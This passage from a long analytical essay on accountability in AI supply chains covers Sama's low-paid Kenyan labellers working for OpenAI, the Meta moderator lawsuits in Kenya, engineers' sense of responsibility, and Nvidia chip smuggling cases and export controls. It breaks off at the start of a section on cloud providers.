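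Technology companies usually buy data work from outsourcing firms or through online platforms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found 17 such firms operating across 43 of the continent's 55 countries, mostly for clients in North America and Europe. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers instead find small tasks on platforms such as Appen and ClickWorker, where they count as independent "work providers". *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that few data workers are formal employees, and that AI companies benefit from the work without having to supervise it or set wages. Nike could say that another firm employed the people who made its shoes, but an AI company that uses platform workers may have no employer to name.

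### Sama's work for OpenAI

Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India, markets itself as an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped over 50,000 people escape poverty. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending it tens of thousands of passages of text, some of them graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture. Workers in Nairobi labelled the passages so that OpenAI could train a detector to recognise such material. The detector could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and remove similar text from the training data of later models.

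In January 2023, TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported that the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The magazine had reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously to protect their livelihoods. The pay figures are therefore well supported. The evidence of psychological harm came from far fewer people, one of whom described recurring visions after reading a single passage.

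OpenAI paid Sama much more than the workers took home. Business Today, a Kenyan news site, reports three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, at $12.50 an hour. Take-home pay was 11 to 16% of that rate. The difference also had to cover managers, offices, taxes and whatever counselling Sama provided, so it was not all profit. WeeTracker's *OpenAI Paid Sama $12 An Hour Per Worker* nevertheless repeats the accusation that Sama pocketed most of the money.

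OpenAI's hourly rate was more than six times the best-paid labeller's take-home wage, which left room for better pay. The usual complaint that technology companies pay vendors too little for them to pay workers properly therefore does not fit these figures. OpenAI could still have required better pay in the contract. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so another $2 an hour for every labeller would have cost at most $32,000.

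OpenAI replied that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health care. It said that counselling was available, that workers could refuse assignments without penalty, and that trained people were meant to handle the sensitive material. This contractor defence is weaker for psychological harm than for pay, because the text that disturbed the workers came from OpenAI. OpenAI could read the text it was sending, whereas Nike needed an auditor to learn how much toluene its contractors' workers were breathing.

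The contractor, Sama, cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, because of its traumatic nature, and delivered the last labelled data in March, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*.

### Counselling, standards and conflicting accounts

In July 2023 four former ChatGPT workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama and OpenAI. One of them, Okinyi, said he had read up to 700 passages a day, many of them about sexual violence, and that he had become paranoid and lost his marriage, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Reading 700 passages in an eight-hour day leaves about 41 seconds for each. The petition claimed that the workers had received no psychosocial support during the contract.

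This contradicts OpenAI's account, and interviews alone are not enough to establish which is right. Booking and attendance records for the counselling sessions could help settle it, and Sama was the company in a position to keep them. It is also possible that counselling existed but these workers could not get to it or found it useless.

ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports a further reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who called the work challenging and said that people should do it "humanely and willingly". The spokesperson said the company had therefore set and shared its own ethical and wellness standards for annotators. OpenAI did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims.

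Nike took a similar step with its code of conduct. OpenAI's statement leaves out whether labelling firms must follow the standards, who checks, and what happens to those that ignore them. Although Nike could demand its contractors' records, its inspections often missed what workers told other visitors.

Since then, data workers have begun to organise. 404 Media interviewed the secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, a man named Asia, who had done the human work behind AI sex chatbots and said it left him with insomnia, post-traumatic stress and damage to his marriage. The association wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Because of these agreements, public testimony comes mostly from people who have left or are willing to risk breaking one.

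Several workers independently describe the same symptoms, which is good evidence that the work can do serious harm but poor evidence of how many labellers suffer it. A survey does not necessarily solve this problem. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers in December 2025, with ten questions on topics such as hours, pay and exposure to graphic content. It reached them through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. People who join a collective may have more grievances or be better informed than those who don't, so the replies cannot represent all Kenyan data workers. A random sample from payrolls would be far better, but it would need the labelling firms' cooperation. To separate the effect of the material from the effects of low pay and insecure work, researchers would also have to compare people who labelled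 violent text with colleagues who labelled harmless pictures.

### Who employs Facebook's moderators

Kenyan courts have been considering whether a company can be the employer of people its contractor hired, a question that American judges mostly answered in the buyer's favour. Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, called Sama a "middle-man company" and described a former university science teacher who began to see his friends' faces within a few weeks of starting the job.

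Two groups of claims against Meta, Facebook's owner, have progressed furthest. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, says that conditions were poor, pay was irregular, and the contractor Sama sacked him for trying to form a union. In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told Majorel, which replaced Sama, not to hire them.

Meta argued in both cases that a Kenyan court had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya, and that it did not employ the moderators. The Employment and Labour Relations Court allowed Motaung's case against Meta to go ahead in February 2023, and the group's case that April.

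That June, Judge Byram Ongaya went further and ruled that Meta, not Sama, was the moderators' "true employer". Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) described the ruling as probably the first of its kind in the world. Foxglove, a British campaign group, supports the moderators and so had an interest in presenting the ruling as a breakthrough. According to Conflict of Laws, a legal blog, part of the reasoning was that the moderators reviewed posts in Facebook's own software.

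The software matters because the test in the Wal-Mart case was whether the company had day-to-day authority over the workers. A client comes closer to having that authority over a moderator who spends the whole shift in its system than over a sewing-machine operator whose factory receives an order and a delivery date. If other courts adopt Ongaya's reasoning, an AI company would face more legal risk when labellers work in its own tools than when they work in the vendor's.

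The ruling came before any trial, however, and the case has moved slowly since:

- In August 2023 Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation, which collapsed in October.
- A judge later found that Meta was not in contempt of court, and said the court would give the case priority if the parties did not settle, DW reported.
- In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases, confirming that Kenyan courts could hear them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.
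- On 12 February 2026 Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both cases but put the rulings off to an unspecified date, as allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026) reported.

Meta has therefore lost the argument that Kenyan courts cannot hear the claims, but it has not yet faced trial over what happened to the moderators. Thirty other former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

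Delay hurts these workers more than it hurts Meta. Many came from other African countries to take the job, and those who lose it may have to leave Kenya, which would make it harder to pursue a claim there.

### When the contractor closes

Sama kept doing AI work for Meta after Sama stopped moderating Facebook. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the layoffs in April 2026 because Meta had ended a contract that Sama had tried to keep. The workers had been reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of it intimate.

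According to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, more than 1,100 workers had reported exposure to graphic and private content, and the layoffs followed their whistleblowing. The first claim seems to confuse the workers who complained with those who lost their jobs. The second may be true, but the order of events does not prove that Meta left in retaliation. Whatever Meta's reason, the workers lost their jobs, as Saga's stitchers did when Nike moved its football orders.

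Sama began to close down in November 2026, according to a letter to its creditors reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The closure shows a practical weakness in the contractor defence, because even if the contractor is the right company to sue, it may have nothing left by the time a court decides. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in the same month the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation that works on the accountability of technology companies in Africa, said that outsourcing leaves workers chasing a contractor. It called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of the industry.

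*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Gathimba was writing about a separate case, over harm from Facebook rather than the treatment of workers. Gunmen shot and killed Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after Facebook posts began to call for action against him. Meareg and two other petitioners say that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Tigray, and the case was due back in court on 12 November 2026. Meta thus faces complaints in Kenya about both its product and its treatment of workers. Iris Marion Young's point about states that compete for factories applies to both, since a government trying to attract an employer may not reliably protect the people who work for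 it.

### Data workers beside Nike's workers

Sama's labellers earned several times as much per hour as the shoe workers at Tae Kwang Vina, who made $54 to $68 a month for about 267 hours, or 20 to 25 cents an hour. But the figures are a quarter of a century apart and come from different economies, so we can learn little from them about which group could live on its pay. It is more useful to compare wages with the buyer's costs. Labour was a small part of the price of a Nike shoe, and a further $32,000 would have doubled the pay of OpenAI's best-paid labellers, so neither company could plausibly say that decent wages would have ruined the product.

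Nike's critics could photograph a logo, but a label in a training set carries no brand, and the worker who made it has often signed a non-disclosure agreement. However, software can record who did which task and when, as Silver Star's computer did for each football. A company whose contractors work in its own system can see much more of the job than Nike could see of a village shed, so it is harder for that company to claim ignorance. The smart glasses also gave customers a personal reason to care, because the footage that upset workers in Nairobi came from other people's private lives.

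A buyer's leverage varies by contract. Meta's departure eliminated more than a thousand jobs, which suggests that Sama depended on it heavily, as Saga depended on Nike. OpenAI's $200,000 was probably a small part of Sama's business, since Sama also worked for Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI could not have threatened Sama with ruin, but it could have refused to send the text without a wage floor and proof of counselling. On the platforms that Egyptian workers use, a single buyer may have little power over pay, so buyers would have to act together or press the platform itself.

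Psychological harm to content moderators is harder to audit than conditions in a factory. An inspector can measure solvent in the air in an afternoon, but post-traumatic stress may appear months after a worker has left, and a clinician has to diagnose it. Inspectors at Sama's office might have seen clean desks and a counselling room and missed the harm. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) approaches the problem through the European Union's data protection law, which gives people rights over the personal data companies hold about them. If the approach works, workers could obtain evidence without waiting for their employer to admit an inspector.

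Both groups faced risks when they organised. An Indonesian contractor fired Cicih Sukaesih for helping to lead a walk-out, and Motaung says much the same happened to him. Journalists helped in both cases. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, an earlier TIME investigation of Facebook's moderators led to Motaung's lawsuit and a successful vote to unionise. The two groups' aims are also similar. The African mapping study found that workers do not reject the work, but want better conditions and recognition of their skill. This roughly fits Zwolinski's argument about choice, and it counts against any remedy that simply moves the contract elsewhere. Platform workers will find it harder to organise because they do not share a building where hundreds of people can stop work at once.

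### Engineers up and down the chain

AI engineers are far better paid and have more say over what they make, yet many also see dealing with harm as somebody else's job. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers on four continents, including four university researchers, seven contributors to open-source projects and employees of eight companies. When asked which questions in the usual ethics guidelines were theirs to answer, the engineers often said none.

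Engineers near the top of the chain, who made general tools, were the most likely to call their work neutral. One researcher had helped develop a procedure for improving machine learning models in almost any field. He said it allowed no abuse that ordinary machine learning did not already allow, but he overlooked that a better procedure would also make a harmful system work better. Another compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer turns some of the pipe into gun barrels. He said he did not know how to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun".

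An engineer in the middle of the chain, who had built translation demonstrations from a free framework and existing models, used both of the defences in this comparison in a single interview. He declined full responsibility for the framework because others had built it, and he left any bias in the translations for the client who would eventually deploy the system to answer for. Widder and Nafus noticed that he said this matter-of-factly and did not seem to be making excuses.

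Further down, engineers could see the harms more clearly but still did not feel able to deal with many of them. A student building software to detect cancer did not understand how the X-ray machine had produced the images, and so could not judge the limits of the data. The technical lead at a firm making virtual reality software for defence companies depended on Facebook's headsets and distribution platform but did not trust Facebook. He could not fix that, but he had some control over who used his software, because his firm vetted customers before selling to them. The engineers generally believed they had more control when what they built had fewer possible uses.

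### How modules divide responsibility

Widder and Nafus explain these attitudes partly through modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts, or modules. Each module has an interface that lets other programmers use it without knowing how it works. Large teams can work quickly this way because one person can change a module without understanding the rest.

A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant might begin with a method published by academics, which volunteers turn into a free pretrained model. A contractor then adapts the model to the site, and the plant's staff may adapt it again. Judging whether the system will treat people fairly requires knowing whose pictures trained the model and what the guards do when an alarm sounds. These facts are at opposite ends of the chain, and the interfaces pass on neither, because they include only what a programmer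 needs to make the software run.

Modularity does not fully explain the engineers' behaviour, because they sometimes dealt with harm when they had a reason to. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with its software, and an engineer there attributed this to the effect of reputation on profit. Bad publicity had affected Nike in much the same way. Another company offered the same framework both as open source and as a download that required an email address, and an engineer preferred the download because it told the company who its customers were. This bears on the customer defence, since how much a seller knows depends partly on how it chooses to sell.

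Some developers thought growth would make it harder to know their customers. The virtual reality firm had met most of its customers in person, but its technical lead said this "doesn't scale". An engineer on a different product expected to lose track of what clients did once there were 10,000 of them. Others had no time for ethics in their working week, or worried that raising it would drive customers away.

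Newer work supports the general finding, with two qualifications. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes failures hard to trace and each participant can plausibly blame another. But it also notes that a company that disowns a fault elsewhere in the chain can still suffer for it, through broken contracts or a damaged reputation. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that responsibility can become just as diluted inside a single organisation, when several teams or levels of management share it. If so, bringing the whole chain into one company would not solve the problem by itself. Widder and Nafus had also seen signs of this. For example, one user researcher thought he was better placed than the engineers to fill in the ethics forms, but doing so was not part of his role.

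Interviews can show how engineers explain their responsibilities, but they are a poor way to learn how common each explanation is. Widder and Nafus recruited their 27 interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and 26 were men. People may also act differently with a real customer than they say they would in a hypothetical case of misuse.

The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released two months after the paper first appeared. Many of the engineers made tools that users downloaded and ran themselves, so the engineers couldn't see how they were used. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) suggested two possible responses, assigning each ethical task to a particular link in the chain and improving what passes between the links. Both are easier for a company that runs its model on its own servers and has an account for each customer.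 An engineer there has less reason to say that nobody can know what the customers are doing.

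## Chips: case reports on resale, smuggling and military use

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look up which account is using it, but once a chip maker ships a chip, whoever holds it can use it or sell it on. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI, known as graphics processing units (GPUs), and TSMC manufactures them. Server makers such as the American firm Super Micro Computer build the GPUs into servers, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to data centre operators, sometimes through a distributor. The operators may use the servers themselves or rent them out.

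Each sale weakens Nvidia's control over its chips. Nvidia has a contract with the server maker but not with the data centre that buys from it, so Nvidia may be unable to enforce the data centre's promise not to resell. Nvidia also knows less about later buyers, because each firm learns about the next buyer only from what its own buyer says. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate under oath in December 2026 that diversion, the movement of chips to forbidden buyers, was hard to control because it probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

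Nvidia keeps some hold over its chips after the sale because large systems need software and repairs. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang told shareholders smugglers would get neither support nor repairs. It also reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much for machines they expected to fail. But the price suggests that export controls have some effect, since a buyer with a fixed budget gets only about half as many servers.

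### What export law requires of a seller

The US Commerce Department requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The requirement covers re-export, so a company in Malaysia that sends such a server on to Shanghai needs a licence too. In this respect the law covers more of a chip's later transfers than Nvidia's contracts do.

A seller must not make a sale if it knows that the goods will reach a forbidden destination without a licence. The export regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company disregards the facts in front of it or deliberately avoids learning them. This is stricter than the test for secondary liability in the Supreme Court's recent cases, under which a seller could know about misuse in general and still avoid liability.

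The department's guidance to exporters gives examples of warning signs, such as a buyer who will not say what the goods are for, an order that does not fit the buyer's business, a customer who turns down routine installation, or a freight company named as the final destination. A seller who sees one has to resolve it before shipping. Without any such sign, the seller can generally rely on what the buyer says, so a buyer who lies convincingly may go undetected.

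The government can also settle the matter itself by putting a company on the Entity List, which makes exports to that company subject to a licence, or by sending the seller an "is informed" letter. With this letter, the government formally notifies the seller that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

### Replica servers in a warehouse

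In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Press reports name the server maker as Super Micro. Prosecutors describe the route like this:

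1. Liaw and Chang got executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers, supposedly for that company's own use.
2. The server maker shipped them, often from the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer.
3. The buyer used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The conspirators wrote false records showing the buyer as the end user, so that the server maker would approve the orders.

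The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The server maker's compliance staff did check, so the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be. They reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Employers in Sialkot had similarly hidden children when monitors were coming.

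The ILO looked for hidden stitching by comparing a firm's exports with what its registered workers could sew. Inspectors could check servers in a similar way, by comparing the number a site claims to run with its power bill. At roughly $500,000 each, $2.5 billion buys about 5,000 servers. If each draws 10 kilowatts, running them all takes some 50 megawatts. Servers sitting in a warehouse are also suspicious, because they lose value while unused.

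On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. They allege that Shao's companies placed orders on behalf of customers in China and of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are at large. These are all allegations, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia.

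If the allegations are true, though, they do not fit Huang's description of a leak three sales away, because a senior executive at one of Nvidia's own customers, a server maker, organised the diversion. The conspirators also allegedly deceived the server maker's compliance staff, so whether the company knew depends on whose knowledge counts as its own.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

Megaspeed was itself an Nvidia customer. In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped supplying it. Megaspeed had resisted Nvidia's attempt to inspect equipment there, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026), and had refused to open some boxes, according to Forlini's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (2026).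 That refusal was a clear warning sign, and Nvidia acted on it without waiting for a government order.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List only in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), 17 months after Nvidia's own block. Meanwhile, Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips, by Bloomberg's count (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). If Nvidia had stopped selling, either another company in the chain supplied the chips or earlier orders were still arriving. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, has asked why the administration never told Nvidia about its concerns over Megaspeed.

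It is much less clear what Nvidia knew before June 2025. House Republicans say that when they questioned Huang on 1 December 2026, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling to the company. Two days later he gave the Senate the explanation about inspections. Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that Huang also told the House he had learned of the block "quite a bit later", but Nvidia's general counsel testified to telling him "right away".

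Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, no relation, who led Megaspeed until 2025. Some US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. He says he did not believe she was a spy and gave her no confidential information. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

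Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate he believed that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or would later do so. His statement covers only what Nvidia thought, but under the export rules a company can also be at fault for what it avoided finding out. Nvidia's file of checks on Megaspeed would be better evidence of whether it avoided finding out than Huang's recollection of what he believed.

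### The shell company in Houston

In a second case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

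Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a New York technology company, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm. Gong's workers allegedly peeled Nvidia's labels off chips in American warehouses and replaced them with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan. The buyers had said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Yuan allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and, after the authorities detained a shipment, discussed what story to tell them.

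US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets", according to KEDT (2025), a public broadcaster in Texas. Whoever took an order for advanced chips from such a firm should have asked questions. The official account does not name the sellers, so readers cannot tell from it whether they asked any, or whether Nvidia was among them.

In a third case, which did not get as far, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

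In 2025, the year Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling H200 chips in the Houston case, the Trump administration cleared sales of the same chip to approved Chinese firms. Allowing these sales while prosecuting smuggling is not contradictory, because a licence lets the government choose the buyer. But a seller's compliance with the law does not show that its sales are harmless.

### Nvidia and its critics

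In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for tighter export controls and more enforcement against smuggling. It said smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about how "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" crossed borders. Anthropic answered that shell companies and smuggling were a "well-documented issue", as Nolan (2025) reports in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*.

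Nvidia had a point that servers are too large to hide under clothing, but Anthropic has turned out to be right that chips were being smuggled to China. The servers travelled as ordinary freight with false papers. Prosecutors say $510 million worth went to China over a period of weeks that included the days when the two companies were arguing about this.

Both companies had money at stake, since tighter controls cost Nvidia sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators". The two also depend on each other, since Anthropic trains models on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia has invested as much as $10 billion in Anthropic, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO says NVIDIA is essentially selling nukes to North Korea*.

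At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that approving sales of advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a class at Stanford that the analogy was "stupid", because a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and he recommends them to his family. He also argued that China's military would avoid American technology, much as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. But Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry had acquired servers with Nvidia's chips.

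Huang is right that the comparison with a bomb fails for GPUs as a whole, because a bomb has no harmless buyers and most GPU buyers are harmless. That does not settle whether to sell a large cluster of the best chips to a particular country, and Amodei was concerned about what China's military and security services could do with one. Both men argued about chips in general, although the decision to sell depends on who is buying.

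In his Senate statement, Huang said that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". This resembles the last premise of the contractor defence, that the state makes the law. The answer is weaker because Nvidia also tries to influence the law. In 2025 it led a successful lobbying effort to strip an earlier export bill, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

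### Tracking chips and switching them off

*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in August 2025, states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and Nvidia argued that hackers would eventually find any such control. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

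Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, shortly after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over possible tracking functions in its H20 chips. So Nvidia was reassuring customers in Beijing as well as arguing with Washington.

The security argument is serious against secret remote shutdown but much weaker against a chip that openly reports its location, because that would not let an attacker turn anything off. Nvidia accepted optional software that the user controls, but a smuggler would not use it, so the dispute is over whether the check is compulsory. By December 2026 Nvidia had its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it.

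The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where chips are, through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called these requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it.

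The time a chip takes to reply to a signal limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in it, and the computer times the reply. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Guangzhou, or in Singapore on a slow connection.

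Delay can only make a chip look further away, so the method is hard to cheat without stealing the key. A replica with the right sticker could not answer at all, but neither could a server that an honest operator keeps offline. A missing reply would therefore be a reason to visit but would not prove smuggling. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it from abroad.

As of 9 December 2026 the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, all export-control bills. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lawmakers had been working on all three bills for months, and publicity about Huang from the hostile hearing moved them forward, much as publicity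 had moved Nike to act.

### Chips in Russian weapons

Most chips in weapons are far cheaper than a GPU. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians, including relatives of people killed in Russian attacks, sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas state court. They allege that the missiles and drones used in the attacks contained the companies' parts, and that the companies were wilfully ignorant of resellers who passed the parts to Russia. Intel says it stopped all shipments to Russia and Belarus after the 2022 invasion.

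The customer defence is hard for the victims to overcome in these suits, because the parts are ordinary components that also go into household goods and pass through many hands. The seven gun makers that Mexico sued were in a similar position, and they won because Mexico could not show that they had meant to help the cartels. The Ukrainian plaintiffs emphasise carelessness, which does not require that intent, but they must still persuade a court that a chip maker owes a duty to strangers in a war abroad and that better checks would have kept the part out of the missile. A location signal would not help, because a component worth a few dollars usually has no internet connection.

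The plaintiffs' better argument may be that the companies knew about the risk. Ukrainian officials had published lists of foreign parts recovered from Russian weapons, and a Senate subcommittee questioned executives of Texas Instruments, AMD and Intel about the problem in September 2024. After that, none of the three could claim to be unaware of the risk. They could still say they did not know which distributor's chips were reaching Russia, but that would be harder for a distributor with its own order records to claim.

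### A chip maker beside Nike

The answers to the four questions about knowledge, control, benefit and refusal are mixed for a chip maker. On knowledge, Nvidia was in a worse position than Nike, which had its own employees in the shoe factories and a confidential audit of one factory. Nvidia had to ask to see equipment it no longer owned, and when Megaspeed resisted, Nvidia could respond by stopping sales.

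Nvidia has more control before the sale. Its customers cannot easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere, which gives it the sort of leverage that Nike used when it made contractors sign a memorandum and open their records. Nvidia could make inspections and location checks a condition of supply, and require server makers to impose the same condition on their own buyers. Some customers would object, as Huang says, but Nike's contractors probably did not welcome inspectors either.

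Nvidia benefited from the servers in the New York case, but they probably earned it at most about 1% of a year's revenue. The servers were worth $2.5 billion over two years, including other companies' parts and margins, while Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year was $216 billion. Nvidia did not need smugglers' money, so it is less likely to have deliberately planned to sell to them, and it could have afforded stricter checks.

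Sellers' usual excuse for not refusing a sale is that the buyer will go elsewhere. Huang made this argument in May 2025, when he said of Nvidia's withdrawal from foreign markets that "our absence will not stop demand" and that Huawei was already stepping in. Huawei does sell AI chips in China, but Chinese buyers who pay double for a smuggled Nvidia server evidently do not think Huawei's are as good. The Megaspeed imports show that one company's refusal can also fail because someone else keeps supplying its products. That is a good reason for rules that bind every reseller, but a poor reason for the company to resume selling.

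Nvidia is in the same position with its suppliers as Nike was, since it designs a product that other companies make. In a one-sentence statement on forced labour, published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nvidia responded*, the company says it is committed to a supply chain "free from any form of forced labor" and to obeying the law and import restrictions. Nvidia accepts that conditions at its suppliers concern it, so it is not using the contractor defence. But it names no supplier, inspection or result. In its assurances in the mid-1990s, Nike at least mentioned a code and an auditor, which eventually allowed critics to show that the assurances were wrong. American courts are unlikely to press Nvidia for more, given that the technology companies in the cobalt case had only to show that they were ordinary buyers.

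## Cloud computing: case reports on providers and their customers

A cloud provider rents out computers that stay in its own data centres. Customers open a subscription, work over the internet, and pay for the storage, processing and software they use. The provider can later close a customer's account or switch off a single service, whereas a chip maker can only refuse further sales.

A cloud provider knows who is paying, how much they store, in which country, and which services they use, but it usually promises not to open their files. Few businesses or governments would store files on someone else's computers without that promise. Microsoft's dealings with an Israeli intelligence unit are the best-documented test of how much a provider can learn within that limit.

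### Phone calls on a Dutch server

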